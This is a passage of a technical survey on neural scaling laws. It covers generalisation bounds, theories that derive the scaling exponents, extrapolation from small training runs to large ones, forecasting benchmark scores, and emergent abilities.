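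Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, set out to explain why. The earlier token bound multiplied the largest possible loss by the square root of the penalty. Finzi and colleagues proved a new inequality that uses how much the loss actually varies. For each token, they compare the loss with the loss that the model would expect if the token came from its own predictions. The typical size of this difference, Σ, tends to fall as models improve and their predictions narrow, though not to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Write C for the length of the file per training token, in nats:

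C ≈ (N/D)·b·ln 2.

With V tokens in the vocabulary, the bound for the smoothed and quantised model is

test loss ≤ training loss + C·ln V + √(2C) + Σ·√C + quantisation gap.

Their worked example has 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, so C is about 0.1:

| Term | What it accounts for | Size in nats | As models grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| C·ln V | Length of the file | 1.2 | Constant |
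| √(2C) | Mixing in random guesses | 0.47 | Constant |
| Σ·√C | Variation of the loss | 0.03 | Shrinks |
| Quantisation gap | Rounding the parameters | 0.1 | Shrinks |

The total is about 1.8 nats. The training loss in this example is about 2 nats, so the guaranteed maximum is nearly twice the training loss but far below the 11 nats of random guessing.

Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. For each size, they took the saved copy from the point in training where the model had seen about 20 tokens per parameter. They quantised the models to 4 bits, and left out the largest because it quantised badly. The bound improved with size, and Σ followed the curve 0.27 + 8337·N^−0.54. (So Σ never falls below 0.27, and the 0.1 in the worked example is too optimistic.)

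The guaranteed gap shrinks only slightly as models grow. The fitted term Σ·√C falls from 0.28 nats at 70 million parameters to 0.12 at 7 billion, while the two constant terms total 2.0 nats throughout. Over the same range, the refitted Chinchilla formula gives a fall of about 1.5 nats in the loss itself. Most of the improvement in the bound therefore comes from the training loss, which the theorem takes as given.

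### How much information a model absorbs

A larger improvement would need C to shrink, so that a model's file grows more slowly than its number of parameters. Finzi and colleagues give an argument for this based on the training curve. Suppose a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender transmits the training text piece by piece, compressed with the current model, and both then train on each piece. The cost of each piece is its loss at that moment, so the total cost is the area under the loss curve, and at the end the receiver has both the text and the trained model. Subtracting the cost of the text under the final model leaves an estimate of the information in the model. If the loss follows the Chinchilla formula, this is

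Σₖ (B/k^β − B/D^β) ≈ B·(β/(1−β))·D^(1−β),

where k runs over the training tokens. (This Σ is an ordinary sum.) Dividing by D gives a C that shrinks as D^−β, with the same exponent as the data term. With β at 0.37, ten times as much text would reduce C·ln V to 43% of its value and √(2C) to 65%.

For the Pythia models, this gave weaker bounds than quantisation did. Extrapolation suggests that it would start to give stronger bounds somewhere between 20 and 30 billion parameters. The subtraction also only estimates the length of a file without producing the file, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

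*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by training a "student" model on text that the student itself generates. At each step, the student generates a numbered series of candidate batches from a shared random seed. A "teacher" model trained on real text selects one in a way that makes the selected batches resemble the teacher's own output. The file records only the numbers of the selected batches. Where the two models make nearly the same predictions, the teacher can select one of the first candidates, whose number takes almost no space to record. Anyone with the file can regenerate the batches and retrain the student to get an exact copy.

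For compute-optimal models of up to a billion parameters, the file took up about 1 bit per parameter, and its size grew more slowly than the number of parameters. At 1 bit, the two constant terms in the earlier calculation fall from 2.0 nats to 0.64. The bound was tighter than one based on a hypothetical 4-bit quantisation that loses no accuracy, and it tightened further with scale. For a character-level model with 247 million parameters, the gap was guaranteed to be at most 0.26 nats per character.

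This is the best evidence so far that scaling up produces models that are simple relative to their training data. The guarantee covers only the student, not the teacher. Nobody has written such a file for a full-size batch, because searching for the right candidate would take far too long, but the theorem only requires that the file exist. The bound is also too pessimistic to guide training. When Qiu and colleagues repeated 100 million tokens many times, the bound was best after about one epoch, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues had found that repeated text was nearly as useful as fresh text for up to four epochs.

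*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures a model's complexity by the number of features active inside it instead of the number of parameters. The two-billion-parameter Gemma has about 16,000 active features. The resulting bound is 9.4 nats, compared with 12.5 for random guessing, so for now it is much looser than the bounds above.

### What a tight bound would leave open

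An ordinary held-out test can also certify how well a model generalises. The test set plays no part in choosing the model, so Hoeffding's inequality applies without a penalty for the size of the model class. If smoothing caps the loss at 15 nats per token, a million independent held-out documents are enough to estimate the average loss per document to within about 0.02 nats, with 99% confidence. This guarantee is much tighter than any bound above, and it also covers new passages.

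There is also little gap to bound in single-pass training, where every batch is new. Finzi and colleagues note that the measured gap is extremely small compared with the rest of the loss, so their bound of 1.8 nats limits a quantity that is already close to zero. These bounds are therefore useful for explaining why a model with billions of parameters needn't overfit, which a test set cannot do.

These bounds don't explain the scaling law, however. Because the generalisation gap is so small, the fall in test loss that the term B/D^β describes appears almost entirely in the training loss as well. A small gap also doesn't show that a model predicts well, since a model that always guesses at random has no gap and an excellent bound. Finzi and colleagues list why training loss falls as it does among their open questions.

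For safety, the assumption about the source of the data matters more. A deployed model's input comes from its users and, during long tasks, from its own earlier output, and neither is a sample from its training text. Researchers have begun to extend the theory to later stages of training, as in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), but a bound of this kind still relates the training tasks to new tasks from the same source. If two models are trained on the forum where every wise bet happened to win, one that judges bets by their odds and one that judges them by their results can have the same training loss and file length. The theorem then gives both models the same guarantee, although their judgements differ on every good bet that loses.

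## Theories that try to derive the exponents

To explain why the loss falls as a power law, a theory would have to derive the curve's form and exponents from properties of the text and the learner that people can measure without looking at the curve.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists at least three distinct explanations for scaling laws and describes the causes of these laws as poorly understood. The theories differ mainly in what they assume. Rohin Shah of DeepMind argued in the Alignment Newsletter that any such theory probably has to assume something about how simple the world is.

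### Data near a low-dimensional surface

Photographs of a desk lamp with two joints may have a million pixels each, but if only the joints move, two angles determine the picture. The photographs then lie on a surface with an intrinsic dimension of 2 in a million-dimensional space. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, assume that a network maps its inputs onto such a surface and uses its parameters to divide the surface into small regions.

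The exponent then follows from geometry. Cut a cube with d dimensions into N smaller cubes with sides of length s, so that N = s^(−d). If the model makes a linear approximation to a smooth function inside each small cube, its error there is proportional to s², and its squared error to s⁴. Since s = N^(−1/d), the loss falls as N^(−4/d), which gives

α ≈ 4/d.

For small errors, excess cross-entropy loss grows with the square of the error, just as squared error does. Halving the excess loss takes twice as many parameters when d = 4 and about a thousand times as many when d = 40. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument to data. The distance from a new input to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so β should also be inversely proportional to d.

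Sharma and Kaplan tested this on artificial tasks where they could set the dimension. A random "teacher" network computed a function of 2 to 19 inputs, and "student" networks of various sizes learned to imitate it. Sharma and Kaplan estimated d from the distances between neighbouring activations (the numbers a network computes internally) in the students' last layer, and found that d was almost equal to 4/α. When they added the outputs of two teachers with 3 and 6 separate inputs, 4/α matched the dimension of the harder part alone, as the theory predicts for a function that splits into independent parts. The relation also fitted a simple image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 well. Bahri and colleagues studied the data exponent instead and found the relation less clear on standard image datasets.

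The evidence is much weaker for language models. The exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues fitted implies d ≈ 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of at least 90 in the smallest GPT-2. They point out that 4/d is only a minimum for α, because a network can learn a function with a simple structure faster. But with d = 90 that minimum is 0.044, and almost any measured exponent would exceed it. The theory also concerns the excess loss, so the exponent should come from a fit that includes a loss floor. The refitted Chinchilla value of 0.35 implies a dimension of about 11 or 12, which is even further from 90. The figure of 90 is itself rough, since the method is reliable only up to about 20 dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan got about 7 when they used the tokens of a single passage.

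Two other results from Bahri and colleagues don't depend on measuring d in a language model. They merged the 100 categories of an image dataset into fewer, broader ones, and the data exponent stayed the same, but adding noise to the images in a similar dataset changed it considerably. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the labels. They also describe a case where the exponent doesn't depend on the data. If a model of fixed size trains on far more examples than it has parameters, the extra loss from limited data comes only from sampling noise and shrinks as 1/D. They measured exponents close to 1 for several kinds of network and dataset. The Chinchilla formula can't reproduce this, because its data exponent is the same for every ratio of tokens to parameters.

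### Many separate skills

Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) derives a data exponent without assuming any geometry. Its learner only memorises, so it gets an item right if it has seen it before and wrong otherwise. The paper assumes that the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+z)). After D examples, the learner has seen most items with a frequency above 1/D, which are roughly the D^(1/(1+z)) most common ones. Its error is the total frequency of the items it has not seen. The total frequency of all items beyond rank k is proportional to k^(−z), so the error falls as D^(−z/(1+z)).

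Michaud and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, apply the idea to skills. They propose that a network learns many discrete skills, roughly in order of how often the text calls for them. Suppose every token requires exactly one skill. A model has an excess loss of 2 nats on tokens whose skill it lacks, and none on the rest. The frequency of skill i is proportional to i^(−1.5), and a model needs 100 examples to learn a skill:

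| Skills learned | Tokens of text needed | Average excess loss | Excess loss on tokens that need skill 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8,300 | 0.47 | 2 |
| 100 | 260,000 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 8.3 million | 0.048 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 260 million | 0.015 | 0 |

The average loss falls by a factor of about 3.2 from each row to the next, while the loss on tokens that need skill 500 drops from 2 to 0 in a single step. That drop lowers the average by only 0.00007 nats, too little to notice in the loss curve. This would explain how particular abilities can appear abruptly while the average loss falls smoothly.

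If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the size exponent in this example is 0.5. The data exponent is only a third, because each row needs 32 times as much text as the one before. In general,

β = α/(1 + α),

so the data exponent should always be lower than the size exponent.

### Linear models

A linear model predicts with a weighted sum of fixed features, which makes it simple enough to solve exactly. In the version that Bahri and colleagues study, the right answer is also a weighted sum of many features. Each direction in the space of features accounts for a share of the variation in the data, and the i-th largest share is proportional to i^(−(1+k)). A model with N features, or with D examples, captures roughly that many of the directions with the largest shares. The loss is the sum of the remaining shares, which is proportional to N^(−k) or D^(−k), so α = β = k. Bahri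 and colleagues confirmed this with random features of handwritten digits. For smooth features on a surface with d dimensions, k is typically proportional to 1/d, so these models also reproduce the surface theory's result.

This theory and the skills theory both add up the tail of a list that follows a power law, but they differ in how data shorten that tail. In the skills theory, the model memorises, so it learns nothing about an item until that item appears in the data, whereas each example in a linear regression gives an equation involving all the features. This is why the two exponents are equal in linear regression but not in the skills theory.

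Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, solve a random-feature model in which model size and the amount of data vary together. They also explain that the power law in the loss ends if the power law in the data covers only a finite range. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) adds that, in such models, the exponent for the scarcer resource depends on the data, while the exponent for the more plentiful one is always 1.

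The obvious weakness is that the features are fixed, whereas a language model learns its features during training. Bahri and colleagues found that learned features scale noticeably better than random ones.

### An exponent from the statistics of text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to what a theory should do, because it predicts the data exponent of language models from two measured properties of the text, with no adjustable constants.

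One of these properties is how quickly the correlation between tokens weakens with distance. If "harbour" appears, "ship" is more likely two tokens later, but only slightly more likely fifty tokens later. The correlation at distance n falls roughly as n^(−κ). The other property is how much a longer context helps predict the next token. Given the previous n tokens, the uncertainty about the next token falls towards a floor as n grows, and the gap above that floor shrinks as n^(−γ).

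Someone who estimates correlations from D tokens of text has sampling noise of order 1/√D. A model can therefore detect a correlation at distance n only if n^(−κ) is larger than that, which limits it to distances up to about

n* ∝ D^(1/(2κ)).

If the model makes good use of everything within that range and nothing beyond it, its excess loss is proportional to (n*)^(−γ), so

β = γ/(2κ).

More text helps, on this account, because it lets the model use words from further back. They tested it on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

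| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| κ | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted β | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured β, smallest 5 datasets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured β, smallest 12 (TinyStories) or 8 (WikiText) | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

On TinyStories, ten times as much text should extend the usable context by a factor of 3.7 and reduce the excess loss to 65% of its previous value. The measurements match this prediction well, although the measured exponent falls as the fit includes larger datasets. Cagnetta and colleagues expect some decline, because the usable context eventually reaches the maximum the model can read.

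The theory also predicts a separate learning curve for each context length n. Dividing the amount of data by n^(2κ) and multiplying the loss by n^γ should make these curves coincide, and for most of the models they nearly do. This is a harder test than matching one slope. The exception is a LLaMA-style model trained on TinyStories, whose curves line up best with a κ of about 0.65. That value would imply a β of 0.25, but the model's overall loss still fits a β of 0.185.

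Some of the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. For WikiText, the standard error is so large that any exponent from about 0.09 to 0.19 would be within two standard errors of the prediction, and the estimate of γ uses only three context lengths. Nobody can count how often every sequence of 16 tokens occurs, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained language models. Models of different designs gave consistent values, which supports treating γ as a property of the text, but the prediction still requires training a good model first.

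They also fitted straight lines to the total loss, although the derivation concerns the excess loss. This lowers both γ and the measured β by about the same factor if the losses cover a similar range, so the two can still be compared fairly. But 0.185 and 0.141 cannot be compared with the Chinchilla exponents, which come from fits that include a term for the irreducible loss.

The formula holds only if the model learns to use the nearby context faster than its usable context grows. Otherwise the slower process sets the exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues found that this condition held on TinyStories for contexts of up to 12 tokens. They expect it to fail for shallow networks and for methods with fixed features, so even in this theory β depends on the learner as well as the text. The usable context in their largest runs was a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. They leave open whether the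 same process governs models that train on trillions of tokens and read 100,000 at a time.

### Power laws without a power law in the data

The skill theory, the linear models and the theory by Cagnetta and colleagues all trace the power law in the loss to a power law in the data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) tested whether the loss can follow a power law without one in the data. They built a random network of 8,192 points joined by about 50,000 links and generated walks that follow a randomly chosen link at each step. They used the sequences of visited points as text and trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next point. These data contain no power law, because the points occur about equally often and correlations along the walk decay exponentially.

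The loss still followed power laws with a floor, with average exponents of 1.03 for size and 0.75 for data. The power law's mean squared error was about 7 times smaller than an exponential curve's for size, and 24 times smaller for data.

They then trained the same kind of transformer on increasingly realistic text. The simplest was bigram text, in which each token depends only on the one before, with probabilities taken from real web pages. Next came text generated by transformers with one and two layers, and finally the web pages themselves:

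| Training text | Estimated entropy (nats) | Size exponent α | Data exponent β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Bigram text | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web pages | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

So a power law in the data isn't necessary for a power law in the loss. It is less clear how far this undermines the usual explanation for ordinary text. A learner that only counted how often each point follows each other point would also show a power law in the loss without one in the data, because sampling noise would make its excess loss proportional to 1/D. It is surprising, though, that the transformer's data exponent is 0.75 instead of 1, and that its loss also follows a power law in model size. Barkeshli and colleagues don't derive either exponent. They suggest that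 power laws may develop in the model's internal activations during training, or that larger models make good solutions easier for the optimiser to find.

The result doesn't contradict Cagnetta and colleagues' theory. In a random walk only the current point matters, so a longer context doesn't help, and the whole curve consists of the within-context learning that their theory assumes is fast. The data exponent was higher for bigram text than for web pages, which fits that assumption. The result is a more serious problem for the surface theory, as Barkeshli and colleagues note, because a sequence of separate tokens has no obvious smooth surface to divide up.

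The exponents also depend on the training set-up. The exponent for model size on web pages fell from 0.50 to 0.35 with a different rule for scaling the initial weights and learning rates, a longer context and larger batches. Barkeshli and colleagues think perfect tuning at every size might remove the power law in model size, because small models often fail to learn things they have enough parameters to represent.

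### A bigram model with limited width

Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, study a bigram model that is too narrow for its vocabulary. An unrestricted bigram model with V words has V² parameters, one for each pair of words. Their model gives each word a fixed random list of w numbers and trains only the wV parameters that turn this list into predictions. They solve for the best model of that width, so imperfect training does not affect the results.

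The result depends on how unequal the word frequencies are. Let the frequency of the word at rank i be proportional to i^(−a). When the sample is large enough for its noise not to matter, the cost of limited width is as follows:

- For a > 1, it falls as w^(−(a−1)), which is a power law.
- For a = 1, it is proportional to log(V/w)/log V as long as w is much smaller than V. Each tenfold increase in width then removes the same amount of error, whereas a power law would remove the same fraction.
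- For a < 1, width hardly helps until w is a sizeable fraction of V.

Enoch and Dohmatob measured the exponent a as 0.935 in WikiText-2 and 0.944 in OpenWebText, and their curves closely match the measured errors on both. They write that their laws for these cases match those of Kaplan and colleagues better than earlier theory does. But when a is at or below 1, the theorem doesn't give a power law in width, although a logarithm can look like one over a limited range. So word frequencies alone can't explain the power law in model size. Enoch and Dohmatob also measure the error against the best unrestricted fit to the same text, so the theorem describes how well a narrow model can fit its data, not how well it predicts new text.

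### Telling the theories apart

Nearly all of these theories can produce a straight line on logarithmic scales, so finding one in the data doesn't show which theory is right. Several use the same sum over the tail of a power law, and anyone applying them to language can usually choose d, z or k to match the curve.

The relation between the two exponents is more informative. The surface theory and the linear models predict that α and β are equal, and in the Chinchilla refit they are 0.35 and 0.37, with standard errors of 0.02. The skill theory predicts a β of 0.26 from the same α, which is much too low. Rare skills may take more parameters than common ones, which would lower α without changing β, but allowing for this adds another adjustable constant to a theory that already has an unknown list of skills. The estimate of β is also imprecise. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla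 runs separately for each model size, β varied from about 0.3 to 0.6.

Other differences between theories don't show up in ordinary training. Enoch and Dohmatob point out that the exponent 1 − 1/a appears both in Hutter's theory, where the number of examples is the limit, and in work by Kunstner and Bach (2025), where the number of gradient steps is the limit. In single-pass training, every step uses new examples, so the two explanations predict the same curve.

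Some theories are also hard to refute because they give only bounds. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) derives power laws in model size and data as upper bounds on the error. The error could fall much faster without contradicting these bounds, just as an α far above 4/d doesn't contradict Sharma and Kaplan.

Cagnetta and colleagues make the best case so far for deriving the exponents, because they measured κ and γ separately and their prediction could have failed. But an exponent alone doesn't determine how much text a model needs. The three training methods that Kim and colleagues compared had almost the same exponent but differed by a factor of five in the text they needed, and a theory of exponents wouldn't explain that difference.

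A few of the theories predict more than the average loss. Cagnetta and colleagues predict how the loss falls at each context length, which shows when a model can start to use a word thirty tokens back, but not how it will use it. The skill theory predicts that individual abilities arrive abruptly and in order of frequency. To forecast when a model will learn to find security flaws, someone would have to define that skill and estimate how often the training text requires it, and the theory gives no method for either. All of these theories also assume that new data come from the same source as the training data, so none predicts how a model behaves on inputs that its training text didn't cover.

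## From small runs to large ones, and from loss to task scores

To forecast what a larger model will be able to do, a developer has to predict the loss that the larger run will reach, and then the score that a model with that loss will get on a downstream task, such as an exam or a coding test. Developers have forecast loss well for years, but their forecasts of scores have been much less reliable, and researchers still disagree about how unreliable they are.

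### Predicting the loss of a larger run

The best-known success is GPT-4. Shortly after its training began, OpenAI predicted its final loss without using any results from the run itself. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the prediction came from a power law with a floor,

L(C) = a·C^b + c,

fitted to models that used at most about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The test text was OpenAI's own internal code, which was not in the training data. On the published graph, GPT-4's loss lies almost exactly on the predicted curve. Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, its compute or its training data.

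The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes scaling laws as empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees, and warns that they may break down beyond the range people have tested. Where extrapolation has worked, the small and large runs had the same kind of data, the same architecture and equally careful tuning. OpenAI spent much of the GPT-4 project making its training methods behave the same way at every scale.

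Tuning is the easiest condition to get wrong. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. At each size they tried many random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and kept the best results. With 4 combinations per size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

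Small models are harder to tune than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random hyperparameter combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28% chance of including a good combination for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. Trying only a few combinations makes small models look worse than they are, which tends to make the fitted curve too steep and the forecast for large models too optimistic.

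Even with good tuning, the forecasts become unreliable far from the data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted the law to several independent samples of their runs. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart farther out because each had a different floor. The same problem affected a comparison of where to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Putting them before each main operation ("pre-norm") gave lower losses at the sizes tested than putting them after ("post-norm"). The fitted laws predicted that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm at larger sizes if the two designs could have different floors, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if they shared one. The small runs couldn't test whether the designs shared a floor.

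### Curves that bend

Hoffmann and colleagues saw a bend in their data. They fitted separate straight lines to the first, middle and last third of the points showing the lowest loss at each level of compute. The lines had different slopes, so forecasts from very small models differed from forecasts from larger ones. The bend suggested that the best model for a very large compute budget might be even smaller than they recommended, but they left this for later work.

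Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that allows such bends. With one bend, or "break", it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f).

Here x is the compute, data or model size, y is the loss or another error measure, and a is the floor. When x is far below d, the bracket is close to 1, which leaves an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. When x is far above d, the bracket is close to (x/d)^(1/f), and the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. The constant f sets how gradual the change is. If c₁ is negative and larger in magnitude than c₀, the curve turns back up, which an ordinary power law cannot do. Each additional bracket adds another break.

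Caballero and colleagues compared this formula with four simpler ones by fitting each to results at small scales and testing its predictions at larger ones. Their formula extrapolated best on 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks, while no other formula was best on more than 14% of either.

However, nobody can fit a break that the data haven't reached. At a tenth of the scale where it happens, a sharp break with f = 0.2 and c₁ = 0.3 changes the part of y above the floor by less than one part in a million, which is far too little to measure. In most of the plots by Caballero and colleagues, the points used for fitting already lay around a break. The formula is therefore good at extending a curve that has started to bend, but it can't predict a bend well beyond the data.

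### Changing the data

A new dataset needs a new scaling law, but developers don't have to start from nothing. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models on six datasets, from general web pages to pure code. They paired models that had the same size and number of training tokens but different data, and found that the two losses were related by

L₁ = K·(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁,

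where E₀ and E₁ are the floors for the two datasets. The fitted curves also predicted the losses of 3.3-billion-parameter models trained with 20 times as much compute. With this relation and an existing law for one dataset, as few as eight runs on another gave a much better law for it than fitting those eight runs alone.

The fitted κ was between 0.88 and 1.13 for every pair of datasets, so under the formula that Brandfonbrener and colleagues use, the size and data exponents for code and web text differ by little more than a tenth. The constant K varied more, from 0.55 to 1.72. Changing the dataset therefore seems to affect how large the excess loss is more than how fast it shrinks.

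This works when developers train on the new data, but less well when they only test on it. For models trained on web pages with little code, each further reduction in the loss on web pages brought a smaller reduction in the loss on code. The curves suggested that even an infinitely large model of this kind would predict code much worse than a model trained on code.

### From loss to accuracy

A correct forecast of a model's loss doesn't show whether the model will be useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical improvements were in line with scaling laws. To forecast something closer to usefulness, researchers usually predict the loss first and then convert it into a task score.

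For the conversion, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, used an exponential curve,

score = a·e^(cL) + b,

where L is the loss on held-out text. If the score is an error rate, a and c are negative. A model with a very high loss then has an error rate of about b, and each further reduction in loss lowers the error rate by more than the one before. Gadre and colleagues could predict average results this way, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that they had to average over many tasks and choose the tasks carefully.

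Scores on individual tasks are harder to predict. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, 2024) tried to predict scores on eight tasks for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. To do this, they trained a "ladder" of 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using less than 1% of the compute of the two target models.

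Their first step uses the Chinchilla formula, but fits it to a "task loss" instead of the loss on ordinary text. This is the model's loss on the correct answer to each question, divided by the answer's length in bytes. The second step converts task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve,

accuracy = a/(1 + e^(−k(L−L₀))) + b,

which is flat at chance for weak models, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. The constants are different for each task. These are the results, in per cent:

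| Task | 7B, predicted | 7B, actual | 13B, predicted | 13B, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

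The first four predictions are within about 2 points of the actual scores, but the average error on the other four is 6.9 points. The errors are largest on ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two sets of school science questions, where both steps made the forecast too low. The first step predicted too high a task loss, and the second predicted too low an accuracy for a given task loss. As a result, the models scored 8 to 11 points higher than forecast. Underestimates are more worrying than overestimates if the forecast is supposed to warn of a dangerous ability.

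Bhagia and colleagues also left out two tasks from their collection because the ladder models' scores on them didn't improve steadily with scale. A developer could make the same choice in advance, but would then have no forecast for those tasks.

### Emergent abilities

On some tasks, small models all score near chance, and then larger ones suddenly do well. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collects many examples of these "emergent" abilities. If the jumps can't be predicted, nobody can use tests on small models to foresee what a larger model will do.

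Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from the choice of metric. A test may give credit only for a perfect answer, or have too few questions to register rare successes. Suppose a task has a ten-token answer, and a model gets credit only if every token is right. Let the loss per token halve with every tenfold increase in compute:

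| Compute (relative) | Loss per token (nats) | Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

On a 50-question test, the first model would almost certainly score zero, the second would get about one answer right, and the third would get about seven. Someone who looked only at these scores would see no progress for a long time and then a sudden improvement, although the loss per token fell at the same rate throughout.

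The score in this example is also predictable. The chance of a perfect answer is e^(−10L), where L is the loss per token, so

−ln(chance of a perfect answer) = 10·L.

If L is a power law in compute, then so is the negative logarithm of the score. OpenAI used the same kind of formula to predict GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. They estimated each smaller model's pass rate from many attempts per problem, and fitted

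−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α·C^(−k).

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest HumanEval coding problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions of GPT-4's pass rates before the model's training had finished. The fits used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The predictions were accurate for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

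This method only works if the small models sometimes succeed. The first model in the table would need about 3,000 attempts to produce one perfect answer. OpenAI therefore limited the analysis to problems that every model could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. This excludes abilities that small models lack completely, which are the ones people worry about most.

The metric may not explain every jump. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites work by Zhao and colleagues in which some jumps remained after a change of metric. Du and colleagues (2024) found that scores on some tasks stay at chance until the pretraining loss falls below a threshold. One possible reason for real jumps is that models learn discrete skills in order of frequency.

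The format of a question can also affect how scores change with model size. Bhagia and colleagues scored their eight tasks by comparing the model's loss on the full text of each possible answer, and this measure improves across a wide range of model sizes. If the model has to answer the same questions with a letter from A to D, it does no better than chance until it has several billion parameters. The letter format requires something that smaller models haven't learned.

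The critique of emergent abilities is right that a score can rise abruptly and still be predictable. But predicting the rise requires choosing the task in advance and finding a quantity that already changes smoothly in small models. The all-or-nothing score is also sometimes the one that matters. For example, a ten-step attack on a computer network fails if any step fails, so its success rate could rise as abruptly as the scores in the last column of the table.

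### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Most popular benchmarks are multiple-choice tests with short answers, so the ten-token example doesn't explain their erratic scores. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed the calculation of the score step by step and found a different cause.

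A language model spreads its probability over all possible continuations, and the options in the question get only a small part of it. To mark the answer, the test software keeps just the probabilities of the options, rescales them to add up to 1, and checks whether the right answer has the largest share. Here is an invented question with four options:

| | Right answer | Tempting wrong answer | Other two together | Right answer's share | Marked correct? |
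|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% | Yes |
| Larger model | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 33% | No |

The larger model assigns the right answer two and a half times as much probability as the smaller one does, so its loss on that answer is lower. It still gets the question wrong because the probability of the tempting wrong answer rose even more. Predicting the mark also requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options, which can't be worked out from the loss on the right answer.

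Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured the effect in five model families on twelve benchmarks by calculating, for each question, how strongly the result correlated with training compute. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the log-probability of the right answer. The share of questions above 0.75 fell to 40% when they used the right answer's share of the probability across the options, and fell further when they used the final mark.

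The Brier score, which gives partial credit for the probability assigned to each option, was hardly more predictable than the right answer's share. So a smooth metric isn't always enough to make scores predictable, though the earlier work on emergent abilities might suggest otherwise. Either the metric must also not depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers, or the forecast must model them.

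### Scores that fall with scale

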